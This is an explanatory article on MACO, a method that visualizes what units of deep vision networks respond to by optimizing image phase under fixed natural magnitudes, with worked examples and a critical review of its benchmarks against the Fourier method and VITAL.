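# MACO: feature visualization for deep vision models by optimizing image phase

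## What is feature visualization, and why did it fail on newer networks?

MACO (MAgnitude Constrained Optimization) is a method for making images that show what a chosen part of a vision network responds to. Fel, Boissin and colleagues, mostly at Brown University and research institutes in Toulouse, presented it in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. MACO is a fix for an older technique called feature visualization, which worked well on the networks of 2017 but badly on their successors.

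A vision network turns pixel values, layer by layer, into numbers called activations. A classifier ends with one score per class, called a logit, which a last step converts into a probability. Feature visualization picks one part of the network, called the unit, and builds an image that makes its value as large as possible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, the essay that set the standard recipe, list the usual choices of unit: a neuron (one activation at one position in the image), a channel (the same detector at every position) or a logit. They prefer logits to probabilities because the easiest way to raise the probability of one class is often to lower the scores of the others. A unit can also be a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted mix of neurons. Some recent work, such as *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal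 alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026), takes its directions from a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary.

Attribution methods assign each pixel in a given photograph a share of the responsibility for the network's output, usually drawn as a heat map. If the map highlights the head of a white shark, the reader knows where the evidence was, but not whether the network responded to the teeth, the pointed outline or the texture of the skin. Fel and colleagues call this location the "where", and they offer feature visualization as a way to find the "what".

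### From noise to an image, and back to noise

Networks are differentiable, so a program can compute how much a unit's activation would rise if any one pixel became slightly brighter. The full list of these sensitivities is the gradient. Gradient ascent starts from random noise, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

Here x is the image, f(x) is the unit's activation and η is the step size. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that training a network uses nearly the same procedure to change its weights. Feature visualization keeps the weights frozen and changes the image instead. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps per image.

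One could instead search a dataset for the photographs that activate the unit most, but these photographs also contain things that merely accompany the cause of the activation. If the top photographs all show dogs on grass, we can't tell from them alone whether the unit responds to the dogs or the grass. In principle, optimization puts into the image only what raises the activation.

In practice, gradient ascent alone produces fine speckle that strongly activates the unit but is meaningless to a person. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 adjustable values. Very few of the possible settings resemble a photograph, and the objective doesn't favour the ones that do. Networks are also sensitive to faint, fine-grained patterns spread across many pixels, which gradient ascent finds easily. Adversarial examples (images altered almost invisibly so that a classifier gets them wrong)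 exploit the same sensitivity.

The network's architecture adds to the problem. Olah and colleagues suspected pooling and strided convolutions, the operations that shrink an image as it passes through a network, because each leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023), whose team overlaps with MACO's, tested this suspicion. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so only that value's position receives any gradient during backpropagation. In two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, the high-frequency content of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step. The same happened in untrained copies, which suggests that the cause is the architecture rather than anything the networks had learned. When the team replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, the excess high-frequency content shrank.

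### Three remedies and what they cost

The usual response is to add a term that penalizes unnatural images:

x̂ = argmax over x of [ L(x) − λR(x) ]

L(x) is the quantity to maximize, typically the unit's activation. R(x) is the regularizer, which grows as the image becomes less plausible, and λ sets its weight relative to L(x). No known formula measures how much an image looks like a photograph, so researchers use proxies. These fall into three families, and some appear as an explicit R while others change the optimization itself.

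Frequency penalties suppress the speckle directly. Total variation, the best-known version, penalizes the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both also suppress real edges, which are fine detail too. They are also hard to tune. *Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in tests on one ResNet-50, images were noisy when the weight on total variation was small and blurry when it was large.

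Augmentations are random changes to the image at each optimization step, such as small shifts, rotations or rescalings. A speckle pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops activating the unit once the image moves, but an eye or a wheel still activates it. According to two theorems in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025), taking a gradient amplifies high-frequency features and random perturbation damps them. The theorems concern explanations of existing images, but feature visualization with augmentations also combines gradients with random perturbation.

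Learned generators constrain the image most. A generative model, such as a GAN (generative adversarial network), learns from many photographs to turn a short code into a realistic picture. The optimizer adjusts the code instead of the pixels, so almost anything it produces looks like a photograph. But one cannot tell what came from the generator and what came from the network under study. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, describe this problem in models that predict brain activity. If a GAN-based method draws a face for the brain's face area, the face may reflect the predictor's tuning or the GAN's skill at drawing faces. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, raise the same objection to generative priors in general. Newer generators still have this problem. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*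 (2026) adds that methods steered by text prompts lose information when they reduce an image to a prompt.

Fel and colleagues describe penalties and augmentations as faithful, arguing that they depend only on the model under study. This slightly overstates the case, because a total-variation penalty is also an assumption about images, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that hand-designed regularizers can introduce their own biases. Those biases are more limited, though, since a preference for smoothness can make an image too smooth but can't add a feature such as a dog's ear.

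### The Fourier method

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Each pattern has a direction and a spatial frequency, which is the number of stripes that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry broad shading, and high frequencies carry edges, hair and grain. Each pattern also has a magnitude, which is how strong the stripes are, and a phase, which is where their peaks and troughs fall. A sharp edge appears where waves of many frequencies line up, so scrambling the phases destroys the edge even if every magnitude stays the same. Programs store magnitude and phase together as one complex number, z = a + ib, or equivalently z = r·e^(iφ), where r is the magnitude and φ is the phase. The inverse transform, written F⁻¹, adds the waves back into an image.

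Olah and colleagues used this to change what the optimizer adjusts. Their method works on z instead of on pixels:

x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication frequency by frequency, and w is a fixed list of weights, large for low frequencies and small for high ones. Photographs have far more energy at low frequencies, so these weights let every coordinate of z cover a comparable range.

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z at frequency k is the ordinary gradient at that frequency times w_k. The step in z is multiplied by w_k again when it is converted to a change in the image, so plain gradient ascent changes the image at frequency k in proportion to w_k². Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that evens out step sizes across coordinates, which leaves a factor closer to w_k. As a result, broad shapes form faster than speckle.

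Engineers call this kind of change of coordinates preconditioning. It slows the growth of high frequencies but doesn't move the peaks of the objective, so a high frequency will still eventually grow if the gradient keeps pushing towards it. Olah and colleagues knew this and said they could not tell whether their preconditioner only sped up the search or also steered it to better peaks.

They therefore combined it with augmentations, and the objective became the average of L over random changes to the image. Accounts differ on how many changes the recipe needs, but roughly ten is a fair summary. The 2017 essay lists six for a network called GoogLeNet: padding, a shift, a rescaling, a rotation, a second shift and a crop. Fel and colleagues mention at least a dozen for VGG, a convolutional network from 2014, and used ten from the essay's companion software library in their own comparisons.

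### What went wrong on newer networks

According to Fel and colleagues, the Fourier method fails on modern architectures no matter how many augmentations one adds. Their main evidence comes from a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence using attention. They used the Fourier method to make ten visualizations of the logit for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They then averaged the visualizations' magnitude spectra and compared the average with that of the ImageNet training images. The visualizations had far more energy at high frequencies. They report that they did not see this excess in older networks such as LeNet or VGG, though they show no data for those two.

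The measurement supports the claim that the Fourier method's low-frequency weights failed on this ViT. It also suggests MACO's remedy of fixing the magnitudes at natural values and optimizing only the phases. The proposed cause is much less certain. Fel and colleagues write that the failure "may" occur because the weights stop working when a model is too deep, but their comparison cannot isolate depth, because a ViT differs from VGG in almost everything else.

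Other findings suggest that it is too simple to say deeper networks let more high frequencies through. Muzellec and colleagues traced high-frequency gradients to max-pooling and striding, both of which VGG16 uses heavily. ViTs have smoother gradients and no max-pooling, and filtering their gradients helped less than it did for convolutional networks. They concluded that something different might be happening in transformers. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) found that removing high frequencies from test photographs reduced accuracy much less for ViTs than for ResNets. This is compatible with the spectrum measurement, since a network may not need fine detail in photographs but still react to it when an optimizer adds a lot of it.

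Depth alone does not seem to defeat the Fourier method either. Bladon and Bent optimized Fourier coefficients, without a generator, through a 40-layer ViT attached to a model that predicts brain responses. They limited their 256-by-256-pixel images to frequencies that fit on a 64-by-64 grid, which excluded the finest detail. All five of their runs for the brain's face area produced facial features. Their target was a brain region's average predicted response rather than a single logit, so the result is only suggestive. Zhu and Cangelosi came closer to the disputed setting by optimizing both magnitude and phase for logits of ResNet50V2 and ViT-B/16. Judging their own images by eye, they report recognizable ladybirds, monarch butterflies and pineapples, though the ViT's images were more abstract and diffuse. Görgün and colleagues, also judging by eye, saw repetitive, hard-to-read patterns when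 they ran the Fourier method on ResNet50 and ViT-L/32, and MACO produced them too. The Fourier method therefore does badly on newer networks, but "fails" is probably too strong, and nobody has shown that depth is the reason.

### Was MACO the first to work on large networks?

According to the paper's abstract, MACO makes feature visualization possible "for the first time" on large, state-of-the-art networks "without resorting to any parametric prior image model", meaning a learned generator or something similar. The abstract in the conference proceedings, also by Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), omits "for the first time" but refers to the largest classification networks and describes the field as stagnating since 2017.

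Two earlier papers from a group based at the University of Maryland complicate the claim that feature visualization failed on newer networks. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi and colleagues visualized internal features of 38 transformer-based vision models without a generator, using only a light total-variation penalty and three augmentations (random shifts, random changes of colour and added noise). Channels inside the feed-forward layers, which have 3,072 dimensions in ViT-B/16, gave readable images, but the keys, queries and values that attention works with, which have 768, gave high-frequency noise. Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the noise to too many concepts sharing too few dimensions, and they found the effect stronger in deeper layers.

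That paper studied internal features, whereas most of MACO's tests concern logits, but the claim doesn't hold for class images either. In *Plug-In Inversion*, Ghiasi and colleagues had already made class images from dozens of networks, including ViTs, using only augmentations, with no generator and the same settings throughout. They made one image per class from one ViT, and a range of other classifiers identified the intended class 77.0% of the time, compared with 35.2% for an older method that relied on penalties. The colours are unnatural, and quality varies between networks.

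Fel and colleagues cite both papers and place them in the augmentation family, which they say still fails on networks such as ResNet50V2 and ViT. But the images they offer as evidence come from the Fourier method, and their benchmark covers that method and an older one that optimizes pixels directly, but neither of the Maryland recipes. So their claim to be first does not hold as worded. *Plug-In Inversion* also contradicts their second claim, to be the first to remove the need for explicit regularization altogether, unless that claim is read with the words that follow, about using a hard constraint instead. They can fairly claim that this constraint, which fixes the spectrum at natural magnitudes, is new, as is their evidence that it beats the 2017 Fourier method on the networks they tried.

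## How does MACO make an image?

MACO builds an image from the same waves as the Fourier method, but lets the optimizer change only their phases. Fel and colleagues write each wave's coefficient in polar form, z = r·e^(iφ), which separates its magnitude r from its phase φ. They fix each r at its average over a large collection of photographs.

### The objective

The formal definition of MACO is:

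φ* = argmax over φ of E_τ [ L( τ( F⁻¹( r·e^(iφ) ) ) ) ], subject to r = E_x |F(x)|

x* = F⁻¹( r·e^(iφ*) )

For an image W pixels wide and H pixels high, φ is a W × H grid of phases and r is a grid of magnitudes of the same size. Together they make a complete spectrum, which F⁻¹ turns into an image. Each τ is a random augmentation, and E_τ means the average over many of them. L is again the quantity to maximize. The best phases are φ*, and x* is the finished image, without augmentation.

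To get r, one computes the Fourier transform F(x) of each photograph x, discards the phases and averages the magnitudes. If one averaged the photographs first, waves with opposite phases would cancel and leave a blur with far too little fine detail. Fel and colleagues suggest using ImageNet photographs and note that one needs to compute r only once.

With r fixed, MACO needs no penalty term and so no λ. It needs no frequency weights w either, because r already sets how strong each frequency is. The optimizer also has half as many numbers to adjust. For one colour channel of a 512-by-512 image, a full complex spectrum has 524,288 adjustable values, and the phases alone are 262,144. (The true counts are about half of these in both cases. Pixel values are real numbers, so each wave appears twice in the spectrum, with equal magnitudes and opposite phases.)

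The more important difference from the Fourier method is that high frequencies cannot grow in MACO, however many steps the optimizer takes, because changing a phase leaves the magnitude at r. The Fourier method's weights only slow this growth.

### One run, step by step

1. Draw every starting phase at random between −π and π.
2. Combine the phases with r and apply the inverse transform to get an image.
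3. Add a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to every pixel. Then cut out a random crop, on average 25% of the image's size, and resize it.
4. Pass the crop through the network and compute L.
5. Backpropagate from L to the pixels, and from the pixels through the inverse transform to the phases.
6. Move the phases in the direction that raises L, and go back to step 2.

Fel and colleagues write the last step as plain gradient ascent, φ ← φ + η·∂L/∂φ. In their experiments they used NAdam, a variant of the Adam optimizer with a different form of momentum. They ran it for 256 steps, a tenth as many as Olah and colleagues used for their 2017 images, with a learning rate of 1.0. That rate would be very high for pixel values between 0 and 1, but here it changes a phase by up to roughly one radian per step, about a sixth of a full turn, and phase wraps around after a full turn.

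The crops discourage speckle, as other augmentations do. They also let the image be larger than the network's input, since the optimizer can work on it piece by piece. A likely side effect is that the same feature appears in several places, because each crop has to activate the unit by itself.

### A worked example with four samples

The smallest useful example is an "image" of four samples in a row, made from a constant and one wave:

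x_n = 1 + cos(πn/2 + φ), for n = 0, 1, 2, 3

Its four Fourier coefficients have magnitudes 4, 2, 0 and 2, whatever the value of φ. The 4 is the sum of the samples, and the two 2s both come from the single wave. Suppose the unit's activation is the second sample, x₁. Since cos(π/2 + φ) = −sin φ, the activation is 1 − sin φ and its gradient with respect to φ is −cos φ.

At φ = 0, the gradient is −1, so a step of size 1 gives φ = −1. The gradient there is −cos(−1) = −0.54, so a second step gives φ = −1.54.

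| Step | φ | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 1.54 | 1.84 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 2 | −1.54 | 1.03 | 2.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

After two steps, x₁ has reached its maximum possible value of 2, to two decimal places. The optimizer has moved the bright peak one place to the right, from x₀ to x₁, but couldn't make it any brighter.

If gradient ascent could also change the magnitude, the second sample would be 1 − a·sin φ, where a is the height of the wave. Once φ is negative, raising a always raises the activation, so gradient ascent would increase a without limit. Real networks respond in more complicated ways, but the Fourier method can also raise the activation by adding energy at whichever frequencies the unit responds to.

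### What the magnitudes fix

The samples in each row of the table add up to 4, so the mean brightness stays the same. Their squares add up to 6, so the total energy stays the same too. Both facts hold for images of any size, because the magnitude at frequency zero fixes the mean (up to its sign) and, by Parseval's theorem, the squared magnitudes add up to the energy, apart from a constant factor.

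The magnitudes also fix the autocorrelation, which measures how closely the image matches a shifted copy of itself. In the example, multiplying each sample by its right-hand neighbour (wrapping round at the end) and adding the products gives 4 for every φ. In a photograph, nearby pixels tend to be more similar than distant ones. MACO's images have the average version of this pattern throughout optimization.

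MACO can still change edges, outlines and the positions of objects, because these depend on where the waves reinforce one another. Fixing the magnitudes does not keep every pixel within a displayable range. No sample can exceed the sum of the magnitudes divided by the number of samples, which is 8/4 = 2 in the example, but this bound is loose for a large image. Software therefore has to fit the values into the network's input range. Clipping is one way to do this, but it changes the magnitudes slightly.

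### The evidence that phase carries shape

Fel and colleagues justify optimizing phase with research on human vision. In a classic demonstration, Oppenheim and Lim (1981, *The Importance of Phase in Signals*) swapped the magnitudes of two photographs but kept their phases. Each hybrid looked like the photograph that had supplied its phases. When they kept a photograph's magnitudes but set every phase to zero, the resulting image did not resemble the original.

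They also combined the phases of one photograph with magnitudes averaged over a collection of images, much as MACO does with r. Many features of the photograph remained clearly identifiable, so an average magnitude spectrum is good enough to show a recognizable scene when the phases are right.

Oppenheim and Lim's explanation is that phase records where things are. Shifting an image changes only its phases, as in the four-sample example, and much of what people recognize in a picture depends on the positions of lines and points. They found the same pattern in sound, where a spoken sentence stayed intelligible with its phases alone but not with its magnitudes alone. They also cite calculations that, for random signals, phase needs between one and two more bits than magnitude for the same error. They did not consider any one of these explanations conclusive.

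The phases do not have to be exact. In *A Demonstration of the Visual Importance and Flexibility of Spatial-Frequency Amplitude and Phase*, Piotrowski and Campbell (1982) manipulated pictures of common objects and concluded that a visual system could work well with very few phase relationships, though they also showed that certain phase relationships can make a scene unrecognizable. Thomson, Foster and Summers (2000) reported in *Human sensitivity to phase perturbations in natural images* that how much error the eye tolerates depends on the picture. When they shifted phases by random amounts that averaged, by their definition, roughly 22 degrees, the change was easy to see in one photograph and invisible in another. This tolerance presumably helps MACO, because its optimizer has to find more than a hundred thousand phases for a 512-by-512 image and will not get them all right.

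Fel and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that human recognition of objects "is driven not by magnitude but by phase". One of the five papers they cite for this, by Guyader and colleagues (2004), calls rapid scene categorization "an amplitude-based process" (amplitude is another word for magnitude) in its title. The two findings may be compatible, since telling a beach from a city at a glance is a different task from recognizing an object. But people clearly use some of the information in magnitude. Thomson and colleagues also cite studies in which the relative importance of magnitude and phase varied from image to image.

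Another gap in the argument is that these experiments tested people, while MACO is a tool for studying networks. The experiments give good reason to think that an image will stay readable when its magnitudes are fixed, but not that a network ignores magnitudes. If a unit responds to an unusual amount of fine grain, MACO's constraint would make that hard to show. Fel and colleagues partly accept this point, noting that an informative image may sometimes need to depart from the natural spectrum.

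### Do the images "lie in the space of natural images"?

MACO's starting image has exactly the average magnitudes of natural images, but its phases are random, so it looks like cloudy noise. The claim in Fel and colleagues' abstract that a constant magnitude ensures that the images "lie in the space of natural images" is therefore false if taken literally.

Thomson and colleagues took 85 photographs of natural scenes and randomized their phases, leaving the magnitudes unchanged. When they blended a random-phase version into the centre of the original, the centre looked fuzzy or noisy and stood out at once. When they blended two random-phase versions of the same scene, no boundary was visible. They also cite earlier work in which observers quickly and consistently judged random-phase images "unnatural".

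The autocorrelation cannot explain the difference, since it is identical in the photograph and its random-phase version. Thomson and colleagues needed higher-order statistics. One that worked was kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme and most are close to the average. They first made all the magnitudes equal so that only phase could affect the result. Photographs then had positive kurtosis, as one would expect if edges produce a few extreme values, while random-phase images had kurtosis close to zero. MACO's constraint doesn't control kurtosis.

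An image therefore needs a roughly natural spectrum to look natural, but that isn't sufficient. The spectrum also doesn't need to match the average exactly. A photograph of a picket fence has unusually strong waves at the spacing of the pickets, and a photograph of a clear sky has unusually weak high frequencies. Almost any real photograph would violate MACO's constraint in some way. The paper's method section better describes the image at each step as "naturally plausible in the frequency domain".

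An advantage of this weak constraint is that r contains no information about ears, wheels or any other shape. A recognizable ear in a MACO image must therefore come from the network's gradients, apart from what the viewer reads into it, whereas an ear in a GAN's image could come from the GAN itself. The disadvantage is that adversarial patterns remain possible. MACO's images must contain some high-frequency energy, as photographs do, and the optimizer can still arrange it into faint patterns that activate the unit but mean nothing to a person. The constraint limits the strength of these patterns, and MACO relies on the crops and noise to suppress them further.

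### The transparency mask

The optimizer can rearrange the image's energy but cannot remove it, so energy that does not help activate the unit stays in the image. Fel and colleagues note that visualizations often contain repeated patterns and unimportant elements, which a reader may mistake for evidence. MACO therefore also produces a transparency mask that fades out the parts of the image that mattered little.

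The mask costs almost nothing because the optimizer has already computed what it needs. By the chain rule, the gradient for the phases is

∂L/∂φ = (∂L/∂x) · (∂x/∂φ)

The first factor measures how much L would change if each pixel changed. Backpropagation has to compute it before reaching the phases. At each step, MACO adds its absolute value to a running total, α. Pixels with a high α stay opaque and the others fade. Mordvintsev and colleagues had introduced transparency to feature visualization in 2018, but their technique required extra code and computation.

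In the four-sample example, all four samples change during the run, but the activation depends only on x₁. The gradient with respect to the samples is (0, 1, 0, 0) at every step, so the mask shows x₁ and hides the rest.

Fel and colleagues compare the mask to SmoothGrad, an attribution method that averages the gradients from many noisy copies of one photograph. MACO also adds noise at every step, but its image changes during the run, and the average gives the first step, when the image is still noise, as much weight as the last. The mask therefore shows where the network was sensitive over the whole run, which may differ from where it is sensitive in the finished image.

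### Software

Two free libraries include MACO, and Fel and colleagues' groups maintain both. One is Xplique, a general explainability toolkit from DEEL, the research project under which they developed MACO. According to Xplique's *Explanations toolbox for Tensorflow 2*, MACO works there only with TensorFlow models, although other parts of the toolkit also accept PyTorch. The developers recommend TensorFlow 2.15 or earlier because some methods may not work properly with Keras 3, which version 2.16 introduced.

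Horama is a small PyTorch library for feature visualization. Serre Lab's code repository, *Horama*, describes it as the paper's original implementation. According to the project's package page, also titled *Horama*, MACO is the only method the library officially reproduces. The library also includes a version of the Fourier method, so a user can run both on the same unit.

Using either library takes a few lines of code. In Horama, the user writes a function that takes images and returns the number to maximize. In Xplique, the user chooses a built-in objective for a neuron, layer, channel or direction. DEEL-AI's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*, the documentation for Xplique's version, recommends removing the final softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. It also says that MACO can optimize only one objective at a time, unlike the toolkit's Fourier method. Both libraries return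 the image and its mask.

The default settings differ from the paper's and from each other:

| Setting | Fel and colleagues | Xplique | Horama 0.3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 256 | 256 | 1,000 |
| Image width (pixels) | 512 | 512 | 1,000 |
| Crops per step | 1 in the pseudocode | 32 | 6 |
| Crop size | 25% on average | falls from 50% to 5% | 20% to 25% |
| Noise | uniform, up to ±0.1 | standard deviation 0.08 | 0.1 |
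| Learning rate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

MACO removes λ and the frequency weights, but users still have to choose other settings, and Horama's developers call tuning them "crucial". Reproducing the published images requires entering the paper's values by hand, because neither library uses all of them by default. Version 0.3.0 of Horama also has a "penalty" setting that is on by default but doesn't appear in the function listed in the repository. The package page doesn't explain what it penalizes. If it acts on the image, the current version again uses a form of the explicit regularization that MACO was meant to remove.

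## Are MACO's images better than those of other methods?

MACO's images score better than the Fourier method's in most tests, including most of those run by the developers of a rival method. They score worse than images from newer methods that use real photographs or a diffusion model. But most of these tests measure how much an image resembles a photograph, and a realistic image can still explain a network poorly.

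### The 2023 benchmark

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and with an older method that optimizes pixels directly. They used three classifiers: a ViT, FlexiViT (a ViT that accepts different patch sizes) and the convolutional network ResNetV2. They computed every score from 500 images, each optimized to maximize the logit of one ImageNet class. MACO used two augmentations, and the other two methods used ten.

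The plausibility score measures how far an image is from real photographs of its class:

plausibility(x) = min over photographs y of the class ‖h(x) − h(y)‖

Here h(x) stands for the activations that image x produces in a network, so the score is the distance to the nearest photograph, and lower is better.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole collections of images. One passes both collections through Inception v3, an older classifier, and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the resulting features for each:

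FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

Lower is again better. The comparison collection was the ImageNet validation set.

Transferability is the share of images that other classifiers assign to the intended class. Fel and colleagues measured it with six classifiers, and the last two rows below show the averages across all six.

| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
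| Plausibility (lower is better) | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| | Pixels | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 230.68 | 241.68 | 312.66 |
| | Fourier | 250.25 | 257.81 | 318.15 |
| | Pixels | 247.12 | 268.59 | 346.41 |
| Transferability (higher is better) | MACO | 80.8% | 64.0% | 91.3% |
| | Fourier | 39.7% | 40.0% | 37.7% |

MACO came first in every comparison, but its margin varied widely. On ResNetV2, its FID was less than 2% below the Fourier method's, but VGG16 correctly classified 90% of MACO's images from that network and only 20% of the Fourier method's.

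FID is probably the weakest of the three scores. The standard Inception features have 2,048 dimensions, and 500 images are too few to estimate their covariance well. This inflates every method's score, so the ranking may still be right, but small differences mean little. On FlexiViT, direct pixel optimization even gets a better FID than the Fourier method.

The transferability results are more convincing. A speckle pattern that exploits a quirk of one network may fool some others, but it is unlikely to fool six most of the time. MACO's images therefore seem to contain something that classifiers in general associate with the class. The drawback is that this test may penalize accurate visualizations. If a network has learned to recognize a fish by the hands of the angler holding it, an accurate visualization would show the hands, and other classifiers might get it wrong. Fel and colleagues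 accept that informative images could score worse on their metrics for reasons like this.

The comparison also excludes methods with learned image priors, because such methods would inevitably do well on FID and plausibility. The same objection applies less strongly to MACO, because it takes its magnitudes from natural photographs and two of the three scores measure closeness to such photographs.

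### How much comes from the crops and noise?

Fel and colleagues also ran an ablation on FlexiViT, removing parts of MACO one after another and scoring what remained. Each row's score therefore reflects all the parts removed so far, not just the latest one.

Without its random crops and noise, MACO had an FID of 324.5, slightly worse than the 312.5 of the Fourier method without its augmentations. Fixing the magnitudes therefore did not improve FID by itself. FID improved only when MACO also used the crops and noise, which fits its reliance on them to suppress adversarial patterns.

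Removing augmentations made the images less plausible but raised their logits for the target class. This makes activation alone a poor measure of quality, but it also means that MACO's more natural images are not the ones that activate the unit most strongly.

The FlexiViT scores in the ablation differ from those in the main benchmark, and the paper gives no reason. It is safer to compare scores within a table than across tables.

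### Do the images help people predict a network?

In September 2023, Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people online for a more direct test. They excluded 17 who performed significantly below chance, leaving 174.

Each trial showed two copies of one photograph, and participants had to choose the copy that activated a given class logit more. A square covered the region that mattered most to the logit in one copy, and a different object or another part of the same object in the other. In an earlier pilot, the second square often covered the background. This made the task too easy, as people who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time.

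Beside the photographs, participants saw either four Fourier images, four MACO images, four MACO images with the transparency mask, or a blank space. Each participant completed 57 trials, covering 19 classes on each of VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT.

The paper reports differences in log-odds, which become odds ratios when one raises e to their power:

| Comparison | Log-odds difference | Odds ratio |
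|---|---|---|
| MACO without mask vs. no images | 0.92 | 2.51 |
| MACO with mask vs. no images | 0.69 | 1.99 |
| MACO without mask vs. Fourier | 0.66 | 1.93 |
| MACO with mask vs. Fourier | 0.43 | 1.54 |

If someone were right 60% of the time without visualizations (an illustrative figure), their odds of being right would be 1.5 to 1. MACO's unmasked images would raise their accuracy to about 79%, its masked images to 75% and the Fourier images to 66%. All four differences in the table are statistically significant. The advantage of Fourier images over a blank space is not significant. Neither is the difference between masked and unmasked MACO images, so the study gives no sign that the mask helps people with this task.

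This is the best evidence in the paper that the images are useful, because the correct answer depends on the network's behaviour and not on how natural an image looks. But the study used only output classes. If a MACO image looks like broccoli, a participant can guess that covering the broccoli will lower the activation without learning anything about how the network recognizes it. A group that saw only the word "broccoli" might have done just as well. The study also had no group that saw real photographs that strongly activate the logit, which other studies have found to be a strong baseline.

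The study also doesn't establish whether MACO helps most on newer networks, where the MACO paper reports that the Fourier method fails. The study's statistical model assumed that each kind of image helped by the same amount on all three networks, and a model without this assumption fitted almost equally well. Participants found the ViT hardest to predict. Their odds of a correct answer were about 1.6 times as high for ResNet50 and 1.4 times as high for VGG16 as for the ViT. But this result includes people who saw no visualizations, so the ViT's behaviour may simply be harder to guess.

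### A second comparison with the Fourier method

Görgün and colleagues, who developed the rival method VITAL, compared MACO and the Fourier method again in 2025. They gave both methods the same crops, noise and other settings, so their comparison isolates the effect of fixing the magnitudes better than the 2023 benchmark does. For each of five networks, they made three images of each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

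They then tested whether the network under study assigned each image to the intended class. They also tested the images on CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. Each table cell gives the network's accuracy first and CLIP's second.

| Network | MACO | Fourier | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.43% / 12.87% | 21.30% / 6.73% | 99.90% / 66.62% |
| ConvNeXt | 66.07% / 7.20% | 60.07% / 2.77% | 99.97% / 63.53% |
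| DenseNet121 | 9.20% / 9.33% | 15.53% / 4.87% | 99.93% / 58.70% |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.33% / 3.93% | 25.30% / 1.67% | 99.80% / 68.17% |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.87% / 17.53% | 17.03% / 10.30% | 89.60% / 55.97% |

MACO beat the Fourier method on CLIP accuracy for all five networks, and on the network's own accuracy for all but DenseNet121. MACO had worse FID than the Fourier method on three of the five networks when the features came from the network under study, but only on DenseNet121 when ResNet50 features were used for every network.

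MACO's low accuracy is surprising, since it optimizes the logit of the intended class. One likely reason is that its objective doesn't penalize high logits for other classes. ResNet50 classified one MACO image of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier and ranked coral reef second. The crops may also contribute, because in this test the network receives the whole image, where every feature looks much smaller than in the enlarged crops.

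These results are still hard to reconcile with the 2023 benchmark, where other classifiers recognized most of MACO's images. The networks, software and image sizes all differed. Fel and colleagues made images 512 pixels wide, while the figures above are for 224-pixel images. But low resolution doesn't seem to explain the discrepancy, because ResNet50's accuracy fell to 2.10% when Görgün and colleagues enlarged MACO's images to 1,024 pixels. They found the larger images easier to read, so classification accuracy is evidently an imperfect guide to what people can recognize.

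They also tested Plug-In Inversion, the 2022 method that the MACO benchmark left out. ConvNeXt, DenseNet121 and ViT-L-32 each classified all of its images correctly, but this is limited evidence of quality because the method optimizes an image to match a prediction. CLIP provides a fairer test, and the results were mixed. It recognized 38.47% of the Plug-In Inversion images from ViT-L-32, about twice MACO's share, but only 1.97% of those from ConvNeXt. MACO is therefore not clearly better than the earlier method.

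For units inside a network, the Fourier method scores higher than MACO. Görgün and colleagues visualized 90 inner neurons of ResNet50 and compared the images with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen visualization activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen photograph from that set. It was 0.26 for MACO, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.56 for VITAL. MACO's images usually activated a neuron less than the photographs did, even though MACO optimizes for strong activation.

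### VITAL and its use of real photographs

VITAL mostly optimizes an image so that its activations are distributed like those of real photographs, rather than to maximize a unit's activation. To visualize a class, Görgün and colleagues used 50 photographs of that class as the reference, and for an inner neuron they used the 50 image patches that activated it most.

For each channel, VITAL sorts the activations from every position in the image, from lowest to highest. It does the same for each photograph, averages the photographs' sorted lists, and penalizes the squared difference between that average and the image's sorted list.

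For example, suppose a channel detects ears and the photographs' averaged list is (0, 0, 1, 6), meaning one clear ear. An image with three ears might give (0, 6, 6, 6). The differences are 0, 6, 5 and 0, so the mean squared difference is 61/4 = 15.25. An image with one ear can have a difference of zero wherever the ear is. Penalizing this difference therefore discourages the repeated patterns common in MACO's images.

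In a study of 58 volunteers, VITAL came first in all three tasks. Participants rated how well images matched a class name, rated how well images of inner neurons matched photographs, and described images in their own words. In the last task, the median similarity between the descriptions and the correct class names was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods.

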